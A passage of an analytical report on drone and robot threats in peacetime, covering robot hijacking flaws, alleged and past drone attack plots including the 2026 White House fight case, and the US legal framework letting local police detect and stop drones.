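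The same brief proposes a shared international database of prohibited designs for 3D-printed drone components. File-sharing sites would remove matching designs, and printers or the software that prepares files for them would block printing. The proposal is modeled on gun control. Thingiverse, the largest site for printable designs, already scans uploads for gun parts after pressure from the US government, and a company called Print&Go has developed a filter that runs inside the printer.

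Drone parts are harder to filter than gun parts. Most countries restrict firearms heavily, so a file for a gun part is suspicious in itself, but hobbyists and businesses often print drone parts for legitimate reasons. Paterson and Khalil accept this and want a short list of blocked parts. However, people could easily evade a short list by changing the design, and a long one would block many harmless parts. Printers already in people's homes would also have no filter unless their owners installed one. The proposal might slow a beginner who downloads the first file they find, and it could alert police to someone who keeps trying. It would do little to hinder a group like the one in Pasto, where police say they found a whole workshop.

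### One flaw in many Unitree robots

Someone other than the owner can also take control of a networked machine. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published two sets of flaws in walking robots from Unitree, a Chinese company. Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots are common in universities and laboratories because of their low prices.

The earlier disclosure, in March, concerned the Go1, a four-legged model that Unitree had already discontinued. The robot came with an undisclosed remote-access service, and anyone with the right key could see which robots were online and take control of them. The researchers found records of nearly 2,000 robots that had connected to the service. Unitree called the problem a vulnerability, denied planting a back door, and switched the service off.

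In September Makris and Finisterre showed that someone within wireless range could take over several newer Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, through the feature that owners use to connect a robot to their Wi-Fi. A compromised robot could then infect others nearby without further help from the attacker. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and said that the company stopped replying in July. After they published, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

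One flaw could affect so many robots because they all ran the same software and relied on the same built-in secret, so anyone who learned the secret from one robot could get into the others. Attackers normally have to buy, prepare and risk each drone they use. A shared flaw would let them take over other people's machines instead, at almost no extra cost for each robot after the first.

Central control has the same benefit and risk in drones. DJI could change the rules for its customers worldwide through an app update, which makes it easy to deliver safety fixes but creates a risk that someone else could gain control of the updates. Networked counter-drone equipment carries the same risk.

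In both disclosures, researchers demonstrated the flaws because they wanted them repaired. A hijacked robot could knock someone over, but spying is a more plausible use because these machines carry cameras and microphones into offices and laboratories. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, reported in 2025 that the G1 was already sending data about its condition to servers in China every few minutes without notifying its owner.

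### Vehicle bombs, driverless cars and armed robots

Most documented attacks with unmanned ground vehicles have occurred in wars. In 2023 Russian troops packed explosives into old armored vehicles and sent them toward Ukrainian positions with nobody aboard. One hit a mine before reaching its target. The Israeli army has used remotely driven armored carriers as bombs in Gaza. Both are state forces with spare armored vehicles and engineers to convert them.

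Islamic State is a more relevant precedent for domestic police, but the evidence is thinner. Footage that Sky News obtained in 2016 showed the group's technicians in Raqqa working on a remotely driven car. But the car bombs that became a signature weapon of the group had suicide drivers, who needed no radio link and could steer around obstacles. As long as a group has people willing to die, remote control adds complexity for little gain. It would be more attractive to an attacker who wants to survive.

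The threat from driverless cars is mainly speculative. In a report that The Guardian obtained in 2014, the FBI warned that criminals might use them as weapons or to free their hands during a chase. The best-known demonstration used an ordinary car. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. The manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. As with the Unitree flaws, a single discovery applied to a whole fleet.

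A robotaxi is a poor choice for an attacker who orders one as a passenger. The company that owns it decides where it may drive, has the passenger's payment details, records video and can stop the car remotely. These controls are stricter than any DJI ever imposed, and they are possible because the passenger never owns the car. The danger is greater if somebody breaks into the company's systems, or if people can one day buy fully driverless cars and modify them.

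Robots that carry weapons already exist. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman who had murdered five officers. In 2024, an American company began selling a four-legged robot with a flamethrower on its back for less than $10,000.

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to look into customers' intentions where possible and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism and does not bind a customer who mounts a weapon on a robot after delivery. Ghost Robotics, an American manufacturer whose robot had appeared at a trade show with a rifle the year before, did not sign. In 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog with a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia.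 Observers thought it looked like a Unitree model, though the company has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. A manufacturer that sells thousands of robots to the public cannot easily track where they end up.

Some state lawmakers want a legally binding ban. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023, supported by Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union, would prohibit making, selling or using a robot or drone with a mounted weapon, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal. California lawmakers introduced a similar bill in 2024. A ban would stop open sales of armed robots and let police act when they find one, without first having to prove what its owner meant to do with it, though the extra charge would not deter someone planning a murder.

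### Do air defenses help on the ground?

Receivers and jammers can work against any drone or ground robot that a person steers by radio, and so can finding the operator. But radar that watches the low sky is of little use on a pavement, where people, bicycles and prams keep moving and parked vans block the view. Ground robots also don't have to broadcast anything like Remote ID, though cars carry the license plates that inspired it. Europol found that European rules for unmanned systems deal mainly with remotely piloted machines and give no clear guidance on human oversight or fail-safes for autonomous ones.

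Older physical defenses are more useful against ground vehicles and robots than against drones. A bollard stops a car whether a person, a radio link or a computer is driving it, and a flight of steps or a locked door will stop most delivery robots. Officers can see a ground robot coming at walking pace, and it will not fall on anyone if they disable it. These defenses are somewhat less effective against legged robots, which can climb stairs and cross rough ground. Legged robots still have to come through an entrance, where guards can treat them as they would an unattended bag.

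## The White House fight plot and other planned attacks

Most drone plots that police have uncovered in countries at peace ended in arrests before any drone flew. The most prominent recent case concerns UFC Freedom 250, a cage-fighting show held on the White House lawn on 14 June 2026, with President Donald Trump and thousands of guests present. Prosecutors allege that a group planned to attack the event with explosive drones and guns, and a grand jury has indicted eight men. They are presumed innocent, and the account below of the alleged plot comes from prosecutors and the FBI.

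### Group chats, rifles and a mother's phone call

According to court records described in Fox News' *FBI says it disrupted alleged plot targeting UFC 250 event in DC*, the members met in a TikTok community called "Vanguard of the Old" and then moved to encrypted messaging apps. Their main chat had about 19 participants. The first complaints date their contact to around March, while the later indictment dates the conspiracy to May, perhaps because prosecutors distinguish early talk from a plan. Their grievances included government corruption, data centers and the handling of the Epstein files, according to Salina Post's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026), an Associated Press report.

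The Justice Department's *Five men arrested & charged in plot* describes how the group allegedly sorted its members into four tiers: people who would carry out the attack, drivers and drone operators, suppliers, and social media influencers. One member proposed five teams of three, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone operator. That would have taken fifteen people, nearly twice as many as prosecutors have charged with the conspiracy.

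The drones were supposed to start a panic, and the gunmen would then shoot people as they fled. Altman (2026) points out in *Alleged Plot On White House UFC Fight* that such a plan did not depend on the drones being accurate or doing much damage. An evacuation can therefore be dangerous itself, so people who protect events need to guard the routes out as well as the sky. Altman is certain that security at the show had equipment to detect and jam drones, but it never had to deal with this group.

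Agents who searched the suspects' homes seized rifles, pistols, a shotgun, body armor and ammunition, and prosecutors say one suspect had stockpiled thousands of rounds. The evidence about drones is much weaker. A week before the show, one member was still asking the others to contribute to a $1,300 fund for drones and explosives. Abraham Alvarez, whom the FBI considers the planner, allegedly wrote that he had one drone and was working on more.

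The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* says that Alvarez gave another defendant, Jordan Rincker, a 3D printer for making drones. Rincker told an investigator that he never meant to help build drones and wanted the printer to make crafts to sell, according to Michigan Public's *Authorities arrest 2 more suspects in planned attack on Trump's UFC show* (2026). The department's lists of seized items include printers but no drone. The trade news site DroneXL found no confirmed explosive drone in the first complaints and concluded that the firearms were the more developed threat.

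The police learned of the plot on 10 June, four days before the show, when a worried mother in Ohio told them about her son's gun purchases and online activity. Investigators interviewed the son, 19-year-old Tycen Proper, in a medical facility the next day and found the group's chats through his phone. Chris Raia, a deputy director of the FBI, told Fox News that encrypted platforms are "a gap for us," which agents try to fill with informants and undercover employees. In this case, he credited the parent.

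Chandler Scaggs, whom prosecutors describe as one of the snipers, had been expecting a ride to Washington from Proper. After Proper's arrest, Scaggs allegedly arranged to travel with someone else. Agents arrested five men over the weekend of the show and three more in the following weeks. Raia said the FBI let the event go ahead because its agents were watching the suspects and knew that none of them was near Washington.

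Officials have given different impressions of how close the group came to carrying out an attack. Vice President JD Vance said the plot was "not that advanced." Dominick Gerace, the US attorney in charge of the case, thought it "pretty likely" that at least one person was driving to Washington to do something. One member of the chats told investigators that he had set out to attend as a protester but had to go home when his vehicle broke down.

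On 9 July, the Justice Department announced in *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* that all eight were charged with conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists and conspiracy to commit murder, the second of which carries a possible life sentence. Proper and Scaggs pleaded not guilty on 16 July, while the other six were still on their way to Ohio, where the court is hearing the case. The judge set Proper and Scaggs's trial for 14 September, but it is unclear whether it began that day.

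Prosecutors have also charged a ninth man, from Chicago, with obstruction of justice. The Justice Department's *Chicago Man Arrested in Connection with Planned Violent Attack* says he helped run some of the group's chats and removed the messaging app from his phone after an FBI agent called him.

### Eight earlier cases

Extremists were interested in remote-controlled aircraft long before consumer drones existed. Paterson and Khalil note that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, looked into using a remote-controlled helicopter. Their brief also mentions the eight later cases in this table.

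| Case | Aim | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2011 | Bomb the Pentagon and the Capitol | The plotter took delivery of explosives | Undercover FBI agents |
| Caracas, 2018 | Kill President Nicolás Maduro | Two armed drones flew | Jamming and a crash, according to officials |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | Damage an electrical substation | One drone flew | It crashed |
| Baghdad, 2021 | Kill Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi | A drone hit his home | Guards shot down the others, according to officials |
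| Nashville, 2024 | Destroy an electrical substation | The plotter had a working drone and a fake bomb | FBI informants |
| Phoenix, 2024 | Attack a Pride parade | Planning | An arrest |
| Belgium, 2025 | Attack elected officials | Planning | A police operation |
| Queensland, 2025 | Not stated | Suspects had explosive material and an armed drone | Seven arrests |

Rezwan Ferdaus, the plotter in the 2011 case, was an American supporter of al-Qaeda who wanted to use explosive-laden model aircraft. Undercover FBI agents delivered the weapons and explosives he requested, according to DW's *Pentagon bomb plotter jailed* (2012). Ferdaus pleaded guilty and received 17 years in prison. SecurityWeek's *Would-be Pentagon Bomber Sentenced to 17 Years in Prison* reported continued criticism of the FBI's role in the plot after his plea. The Justice Department said its recorded conversations would have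 shown Ferdaus planning violence from 2010 until his arrest in September 2011.

The Nashville case was similar. Skyler Philippi, a white supremacist, told an FBI source about his plans, according to ABC News' *Man pleads guilty to neo-Nazi-inspired plot to bomb Nashville energy facility* (2025). The Nashville Scene reports that he built and tested a drone himself, but that informants supplied the pipe bombs, which were inert. When agents arrested Philippi in November 2024, the drone was switched on and the bomb was "armed," in the Justice Department's words, though it could not have exploded. He pleaded guilty in September 2025.

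The drones took off in Caracas and Baghdad, and soldiers were guarding both targets. Paterson and Khalil link the attempt on Maduro to defectors from the Venezuelan military. Venezuela's interior minister said that security forces had pushed one drone off course electronically and that the other had crashed into a building. In Baghdad, Iraqi officials said that guards had shot down two of three drones. The third reached the prime minister's home and injured some of his guards, but he escaped serious harm. Both governments had a reason to make their guards look good.

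The Pennsylvania drone came down near the substation without causing damage. Paterson and Khalil blame far-right accelerationists, extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. That is doubtful because, according to a 2021 federal intelligence bulletin, investigators had not identified the operator.

Much less is public about the Phoenix, Belgian and Queensland cases. The Phoenix suspect was a teenager allegedly inspired by Islamic State, and the Belgian plot was also jihadist. In Queensland, police found 20 kilograms of explosive material, homemade guns and a drone carrying a bomb. Paterson and Khalil do not say what first led police to any of these suspects.

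Attackers have also used drones to prepare for shootings. The gunman who wounded Trump in July 2024 had flown a drone to scout the site, as the Christchurch attacker had done at the mosques.

### Who or what stopped the plots

There are nine plots, counting the White House case. In six of them, police made arrests before any drone took off. A relative's tip exposed one of the six, and informants or undercover agents exposed two. The public accounts leave out how the other three were discovered. Drones flew in the remaining three plots. A technical failure ended one, and some mix of failure and active defense ended the other two.

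Equipment or gunfire aimed at the drones therefore helped in at most two of the nine cases, both of them attacks on national leaders with military guards, and stopped none of the five American plots.

Most of these cases didn't test counter-drone equipment, because the police acted first or nobody had installed any, so they don't show that it is useless. The plotters were most exposed when they needed help from other people. Ferdaus and Philippi both needed explosives, and both got them from people working for the FBI. The alleged White House group needed recruits and money, so its plans circulated among some 19 people, and the mother of one of them noticed the guns. This fits the argument that domestic attackers face bottlenecks well before a flight. It also suggests that a phone line for worried relatives, with people who follow up the calls, may protect a city more cheaply than another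 radar.

### The plots we do not hear about

These nine cases are not a fair sample of drone plots. A plot usually becomes public through an arrest or an attack. If a plotter loses interest, or gives up because the drone won't work, nobody may find out. The tally probably overstates how often tips and informants work, because plots whose members keep quiet are the hardest to find.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 20 plots, 15 by people who discuss their plans with others and five by people who tell nobody. If police uncover 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, they find 13 plots, 12 of them by people who talked, and miss seven, four of them by people who told nobody. Somebody who studied only the arrests would think informants and relatives were an almost complete defense, and would learn little about the plots most likely to reach the day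 of the attack.

The bias does not entirely favor the attackers, since some of those seven would fail on their own, from lack of skill or nerve. No one could keep a successful drone bombing in a peaceful city secret, so we can be fairly confident about the number of successes, even though we cannot tell how many people tried.

Undercover operations also make it harder to judge what plotters could have done on their own. In both the Ferdaus and Nashville cases, the FBI provided the explosives, or what looked like them. Those two plots seem to have come closer to an attack than most of the others, but the plotters got past what is usually the hardest step, obtaining explosives, only with the government's help. The cases are good evidence of intent to carry out a drone attack, but they don't show much about whether the plotters were able to.

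Critics of stings go further and suspect that some of the plotters would have done nothing without the FBI's help. This is hard to test, because once the FBI steps in, no one can see what they would have done alone. There is less reason to suspect this of Philippi, who built and flew the drone himself. The police also cannot safely wait to see whether a man looking for explosives will find a real seller.

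The Queensland case is the most worrying on this point. If the police account is right and no informant supplied the materials, a domestic group had both a drone and a bomb to put on it.

### How much comfort to take

Raia told Fox News that a drone attack in the United States is "only a matter of time." Paterson and Khalil also believe the threat is growing. Four of the nine cases fall in the thirteen years from 2011 to 2023 and five in the three years since, which seems to support them. But nine cases is a small sample, and most come from a brief that argues the threat is increasing. Police and journalists have also become more alert to drones, so reporters may now call a plot a "drone plot" when it involved only a half-formed idea about a drone, whereas ten years ago they might have described only the guns.

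The count also depends on which cases one includes. Paterson and Khalil mention a PhD student whom British police arrested in 2023 for 3D-printing attack drones for Islamic State. Adding him would make the rise a little less steep.

People who think officials exaggerate the threat can cite the White House case. Prosecutors took the group very seriously, but as far as the complaints show, it had one drone and no working explosives. Altman notes that many of the plots the FBI disrupts had little chance of working as intended, but adds that the plotters can still be dangerous. DroneXL warns against dismissing the case because of the missing drones, which overlooks the rifles, and against using it to justify spending on counter-drone equipment, since investigators stopped the plot.

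The lack of a successful attack is only somewhat reassuring. When Raia spoke in June 2026, nearly fifteen years had passed since Ferdaus's arrest without a mass-casualty drone attack in the United States. If such attacks happened at random, once every five years on average, there would be only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in fifteen years, so they are probably rarer than that. But if they averaged one every fifteen years, the chance of seeing none would be 37%, so the record doesn't rule out that rate.

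The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed the same since 2011, when drones were harder to fly and fewer people owned them. If the risk changed around 2023, only the last three years are much use for estimating it, and three years without an attack can rule out a rate as high as one attack a year with no more confidence than the original calculation had.

The known plots give little reason to expect frequent drone bombings by amateurs, most of whom seem to have got no further than the explosives or confided in the wrong person. The plots are much less useful for judging the threat from a skilled person working alone, or from a proxy whose foreign sponsor supplies what the FBI pretended to supply to Ferdaus.

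## Who may bring down a drone in the United States

Investigators broke up the alleged White House plot by arresting people, which requires no special law about drones, but bringing down a drone does require one. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and its control link as a communication, so for years a sheriff's deputy who disabled a drone over a crowd risked committing a federal crime. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 removed most of that risk for state and local officers who complete federal training, but the owners of stadiums and power plants still face it.

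### The laws that stood in the way

Congress passed the laws below before consumer drones existed, to protect things like airliners, phone calls and radio services. Together, they apply to almost every way of stopping a drone and some ways of detecting one.

| Law | What it forbids | What it could stop a defender from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Sabotage Act | Damaging, disabling or destroying an aircraft | Shooting a drone, ramming it or burning it with a laser |
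| Aircraft piracy law | Seizing an aircraft | Taking control of a drone and landing it |
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the contents of communications | Watching a drone's video or reading its commands |
| Pen register law | Recording which devices are communicating | Logging the serial numbers of a drone and its controller |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering a computer without permission | Protocol takeover |
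| Satellite interference law | Disrupting satellite transmissions | Jamming satellite navigation |
| Section 333 of the Communications Act | Willfully interfering with authorized radio signals | Jamming the control link |

The Congressional Research Service describes these conflicts as possible rather than certain, but few police chiefs would want a court to settle the question in a case against one of their officers.

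The Wiretap Act and the pen register law also made some drone detection legally risky, because decoding a control link to find the pilot might count as an illegal interception. The law firm Fox Rothschild complains that the Justice Department raised this possibility in a "cursory and flawed" analysis and then left it unresolved for years. Radar, cameras and microphones did not carry this risk, because they do not intercept communications.

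Wiegmann (2022), a Justice Department official, testified to the Senate in *Statement of Brad Wiegmann* that these criminal laws also bind the government. A judge can authorize some interceptions, but nobody can get a court order in the time a drone takes to cross a parking lot.

### The 2018 exemption and the 121,000 events

In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and DHS from the criminal laws when they protected certain facilities and events (6 U.S.C. § 124n). GAO's *Federal Efforts to Address Unauthorized Drone Flights Near Airports* (2024) lists Defense and Energy as the other two departments with such powers. The 2018 exemption was temporary, and a senator said in *Senate Hearing 119-213* that Congress had extended it eight times. It did not allow permanent protection of civilian airports, power plants or refineries. It also gave state and local police no powers, but Congress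 later amended section 124n to include local police.

Wiegmann testified that local officials had requested a Special Event Assessment Rating, a federal score that could lead to drone protection, for 121,000 events, and that the government had granted protection to 70. One account of the shortage describes the 121,000 as requests for protection and says 77 were granted. Many organizers may have wanted the rating for other reasons, so 121,000 is better read as an upper limit on demand than as a count of refusals.

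Federal counter-drone protection was scarce. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the FBI testified that the FBI had protected about 0.05% of some 90,000 eligible events a year, according to Insurance Journal's *Increasing Drone Incidents Near Airports, Stadiums Prompt Alarm, Officials Say* (2025). That is about 45 events a year. Steven Willoughby, a DHS counter-drone official, said federal teams covered the Super Bowl but not the more than 200 other games in the professional football season.

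At the 70 events Wiegmann counted, FBI teams detected 974 unauthorized drones, or about 14 per event. They located the pilot in 279 cases and tried to stop the drone in only 50. Even teams with full legal power to stop drones therefore seldom used it, and a local force that could only detect drones and find pilots could have done much of the same work.

In 2022 the Biden administration proposed letting up to 12 local agencies a year join a trial of counter-drone powers. The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump later signed as part of the annual defense bill, opened the powers to any state or local police or prison agency that met the conditions. The idea had support in both parties. Three days before the signing, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 3481* (2025), a separate bill with the same purpose.

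### Certificates, equipment lists and the decision to act

The Act exempts officers who meet its conditions from six of the seven laws in the table, but not from Section 333, the jamming ban. DHS and the Justice Department put an interim rule into force on 1 July 2026 and took comments afterward, partly because of the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary, according to Morgan Lewis' *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026). The details below come from the rule itself, the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*.

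Officers can earn two certificates, and only the FBI's National Counter-UAS Training Center in Huntsville, Alabama, issues them. The detection and warning certificate requires a free online course and a test. Its holders may use equipment that intercepts control signals, warn pilots, and confiscate drones that are no longer flying. The mitigation certificate normally requires a two-week residential course, in which officers must show they can use each type of equipment it covers. They also need the FAA certificate that commercial drone pilots hold. Catching a flying drone by hand or in a net counts as mitigation, but hanging a net from a prison wall does not, because pilots have to avoid it like any other obstacle.

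The officers' agency needs a written policy, which its lawyers must review and which must provide for telling the public that the agency may use these powers.

Two lists control what the agency may use. The Authorized Technologies List covers types of equipment, and the Authorized Systems List covers specific models that six federal bodies have evaluated. Until the second list includes at least one model of a given type, agencies may use any model of that type if the operator has completed the manufacturer's training. DroneXL (2026) noted that the rule does not include the equipment list. Agencies see both lists through an FBI portal, so outsiders cannot check what their local police may use.

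On 9 November 2026 the Transportation Department announced a joint process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone equipment while limiting the risk to civilian aircraft (Newsweek, *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats*, 2026). The lack of agreement between agencies had already caused trouble near El Paso.

Before stopping a drone, the operator must reasonably conclude that it is a credible threat, which means being able to say how it puts people or a protected place at risk. The evidence might be a suspicious attachment, a flight toward a crowd, or a pilot who ignores warnings. Earlier drone flights at the same place can support the decision, but there must also be some sign that this drone is a danger now.

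The response must then be proportionate. The operator has to choose the least disruptive method that would work and may not act if stopping the drone would endanger the public more than leaving it alone. A commander can order the operator to hold off but cannot order them to act if they judge that the conditions are not met. The agency may not punish an operator for declining in good faith. This is a sensible protection against a police chief who overreacts, although it leaves a hard decision to one person who may have about a minute to make it.

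### A county fair

Suppose a county fair runs from Thursday to Sunday in September. None of the sheriff's 30 deputies is certified in drone mitigation, but a city police department an hour away has two officers who are.

In June the sheriff and the city sign a written mutual aid agreement. The rule allows such agreements so that small forces do not have to buy equipment or train their own operators. The city police will run the counter-drone work and be responsible for it. The deputies will look for pilots and move people out of danger.

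At least 30 days before the fair, the city sends a notice through a federal portal with the dates, location, equipment and radio settings. The city may go ahead without a reply from DHS or the Justice Department, because the notice is not a request for permission. It must coordinate with the FAA, which may restrict flights over the fairground. Any equipment that transmits needs authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

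A week before the fair, the city submits an operations plan that a lawyer has certified and a senior police official has signed. The official who signs may not also serve as the operator. The plan lists the aircraft the police expect, including a medical helicopter and the fair's own camera drone, and names who will deal with a bomb.

On Saturday at 8:15 p.m., the equipment detects a drone above the Ferris wheel. The drone is broadcasting Remote ID, and deputies find its pilot, a teenager in the parking lot, who lands it. Judging by the FBI's 70 events, this outcome is more likely than an interception.

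At 8:50 a second drone approaches the grandstand with something hanging underneath. It is not broadcasting, it does not match any aircraft in the plan, and the pilot does not respond to a warning. The operator decides that the threat is credible. Shooting the drone down could injure people in the stands, so at 8:51 she uses protocol takeover to land it in an empty paddock. Her team must notify the FAA's air traffic contact within five minutes, or as soon as practicable, and again when the action ends. A bomb squad examines the package. Even if it is harmless, the operator has followed the rule as long as her judgment was reasonable given what she knew at 8:51.

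The department must report what happened within 48 hours, by Monday evening. If the takeover had also brought down the fair's camera drone, the department would have had to tell the FBI and DHS immediately.

The drone may already be on the ground by the time air traffic control hears about the takeover. The call can still help pilots if the equipment stays on, but the earlier coordination with the FAA probably protects them more.

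Without the agreement, the deputies could only have searched for the pilot and cleared the stands. A deputy who shot at the drone would have had no protection under the Act, even with the online certificate and even to save lives. When life is in imminent danger, the rule's emergency exception lets an agency act first and send the required notices within two hours, but only if the agency already has certified operators and authorized equipment.

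This procedure suits a fair scheduled months ahead but is a poor fit for a vigil that forms overnight, when the police would have to explain why they could not give 30 days' notice or else rely on the emergency exception. Places with regular needs, such as stadiums and prisons, can get a standing plan for up to a year, though each event still requires coordination with the FAA and FCC.

### Too few trained officers

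By 1 July 2026, the Huntsville center had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies. *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026) counted more than 18,500 police and prison agencies that depend on the center, so about one in 400 had a trained officer. The shortage also affects equipment, because $500 million in federal grants depends on the same certification.

The FBI expects to train another 250 mitigation officers by the end of the next fiscal year, in September 2027, according to FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn't keeping pace with demand*. By then, the bureau expects to have trained about 1,000 people over three years, presumably including federal staff. At 250 a year, training one officer for every agency would take 74 years.

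That comparison exaggerates the problem, because mutual aid means that most agencies don't need their own operator. But even 200 regional teams of five would require 1,000 officers. Training them would take about four years at the planned rate, which is most of the time left before the Act's powers expire on 31 December 2031. One operator per agency would not be enough either. Charles Werner, who directs the nonprofit DroneResponders, told FedScoop that some departments with one trained officer needed 16 hours of coverage but could manage only six, because the officer had other duties.

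Rohlfing proposes that the FBI train instructors, who would then teach an approved course in their own states. He accepts that standards might slip but points to the National Incident Management System, a national framework for emergency response that states teach to federal standards. The comparison is not very reassuring, because an officer badly trained to organize a response is less dangerous than one badly trained to use a jammer near an airport. The FBI could reduce the risk by testing every graduate itself.

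The interim rule, issued a week after Rohlfing's article, makes a smaller change by allowing the Attorney General to let other federal training centers teach the mitigation course. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, object on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that relying on one site creates an unnecessary bottleneck. In their letter, published in late October, they were still asking for changes in the final rule.

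On 6 October, 29 governors from both parties asked for more training places at Huntsville, regional courses, and wider access for the National Guard. Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, reports that they also want a dedicated course for prison staff. The rule already provides for a shorter prison course, which the governors evidently think is inadequate.

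More places may not be enough. Matt Whitehead, a White House security official, compared counter-drone teams to bomb squads, which are expensive and need constant practice. If the comparison holds, an officer who covers one fair a year will not stay skilled. That would be another reason to prefer regional teams, but Whitehead admitted that officials do not yet know whether the bomb squad is the right model.

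### Whether local police may jam

On 2 July 2026 the FCC took four steps to let local police use equipment that transmits. FCC staff gave qualified agencies nationwide permission to transmit for 180 days and let manufacturers sell them approved equipment. They also ruled that Section 333 does not prevent these agencies from jamming drones under the Act, and explained when private companies may test jammers. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* (2026) describes these steps, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) covers them in more detail.

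The ruling on jamming depends on derivative immunity, the idea that someone carrying out a federal task can share the federal government's legal protection. Section 333 does not apply to the federal government's own counter-drone work, and FCC staff reasoned that local officers could share this immunity because they work under federal training, equipment approval and oversight.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC on 3 August to reconsider all four actions. It argues that Congress chose which laws to set aside and left out Section 333, so the FCC cannot add it. It also argues that derivative immunity protects only agents of the federal government, whereas the interim rule describes local agencies as acting independently.

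CTIA seems to have the better reading of the text. The interim rule describes a local agency as acting "under its own certified authority" even when a federal agency coordinates the operation. The FCC (2026) also acknowledges that the Act leaves the ordinary requirement for radio authorization in place. But Congress set aside the criminal law against satellite interference, and the FCC helps maintain the list of approved equipment. Both would be odd if Congress had meant to forbid all jamming.

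The industry's practical requests are easier to accept. CTIA wants a monitored trial before wider use, coordination with the networks that jamming might affect, and a contact who can have a jammer switched off if it causes interference. Jamming a drone controlled over the mobile phone network, for example, could also cut off phones in the crowd.

The FCC accepted replies on the petitions until 29 September. Its nationwide permission to transmit, counted from 2 July, expires on 29 December 2026 unless the FCC acts. That permission covers only models on the Authorized Systems List, so an agency using an unlisted jammer would need separate FCC authorization, even where the interim rule allows the equipment. If CTIA wins, local police could still find pilots and use nets or other physical methods, but they might lose the tools that can stop a drone without making it fall on someone.

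### What police may watch and keep

Equipment that reads a drone's control link may also pick up its video. The rule counts video as a control communication if the pilot relies on it to steer, and officers do not have to determine whether this is the case while the drone is in the air. They may look at other captured material only as needed to detect, track, identify or stop the drone. If it becomes clear that the pilot is not using a video stream for control, they must stop intercepting it.

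Agencies must delete recorded control communications within 180 days, with exceptions for investigations, lawsuits, continuing security operations and laws that require them to keep records. They must delete irrelevant material as soon as practicable. They must also log how they use their powers and keep the log for at least six years. They can keep anonymous statistics about drone activity indefinitely.

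The rule also bars officers from treating protest, reporting or other activity protected by the First Amendment as evidence of a threat, and from using counter-drone powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt it. The word "solely" weakens this protection, because an agency could still use those powers against protected activity if it also had a security reason. For example, if a journalist flies a drone over a protest where the FAA has restricted drones, police can cite the restriction as a sign of danger, regardless of what they think of the filming.

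Enforcement is also uneven. An agency that knowingly skips the required federal coordination, including the call to air traffic control, can be fined up to $100,000 per violation. An agency that keeps a journalist's video too long faces no fine under the Act, though auditors may find the violation and the FBI can suspend the agency. The rule doesn't give the journalist a right to sue over a violation, although the Constitution and other laws still apply.

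Wiegmann told the Senate in 2022 that the Justice Department's systems collected a drone's model, serial number and location, as well as its controller's location, and could not read text messages or listen to phone calls. That is somewhat reassuring about federal equipment at the time, but it is hard to know whether the same is true of local police systems because the public cannot see the list of models police may use.

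### Owners of stadiums and power plants

Private owners still have no authority to stop a drone. Only officers and employees of police and prison agencies may use the new powers, and they cannot delegate those powers to a contractor. A stadium can pay a company to maintain a jammer for the police, but not to operate it or decide when a drone is a threat. The ban on delegation also covers "turnkey" services in which police approval is only a formality.

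Site owners may use radar, cameras and microphones to detect drones, subject to the usual radio rules, and call the police when they find one. At a remote power plant, the drone may leave before the police arrive. This is less of a problem for stadiums, because police can draw up standing plans for recurring events, according to Morgan Lewis.

As a partial remedy, the FAA (2026) has proposed letting operators of certain fixed sites ask it to restrict drone flights nearby if they show that this is necessary for safety or security. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm, points out that many of these sites could release hazardous substances if an attack damaged them. A restriction would not let site operators interfere with a drone, but it would give police a clearer reason to act, as the no-fly zones around prisons in England and Wales do.

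The ban makes sense because a company might mistake a lawful drone for a threat, or use a jammer to keep journalists from filming a chemical leak. These concerns are much weaker when the company only wants to find the drone. In 2022 the administration proposed letting the owners of airports and critical infrastructure use approved detection equipment that reads control signals, but not jam or take over a drone. This would help guards direct police to the pilot while leaving the decision to use force to public officers.

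Congress may return to the question. Local agencies must report how many requests for protection they receive from airports and infrastructure owners, how many they cannot meet, and why. The FBI must then assess whether local police can fully protect these sites and, if not, recommend how to extend counter-drone powers to their owners. The local agencies' figures should measure unmet demand better than the 121,000 requests for ratings, because they will count owners who asked for protection.

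## Stadium defense at the 2026 World Cup

The United States hosted 78 World Cup matches in 11 cities over 39 days. The federal rule that lets local police stop drones took effect on 1 July 2026, twenty days into the tournament. By mid-July, federal and local teams had detected almost 1,600 drones in closed airspace and seized more than 700. Nobody has reported that any of them carried a weapon, and officials said that drones caused no major disruption. No other peacetime event has produced such a large record of drone defense, but nearly all of it concerns hobbyists.

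### Closed airspace and borrowed powers

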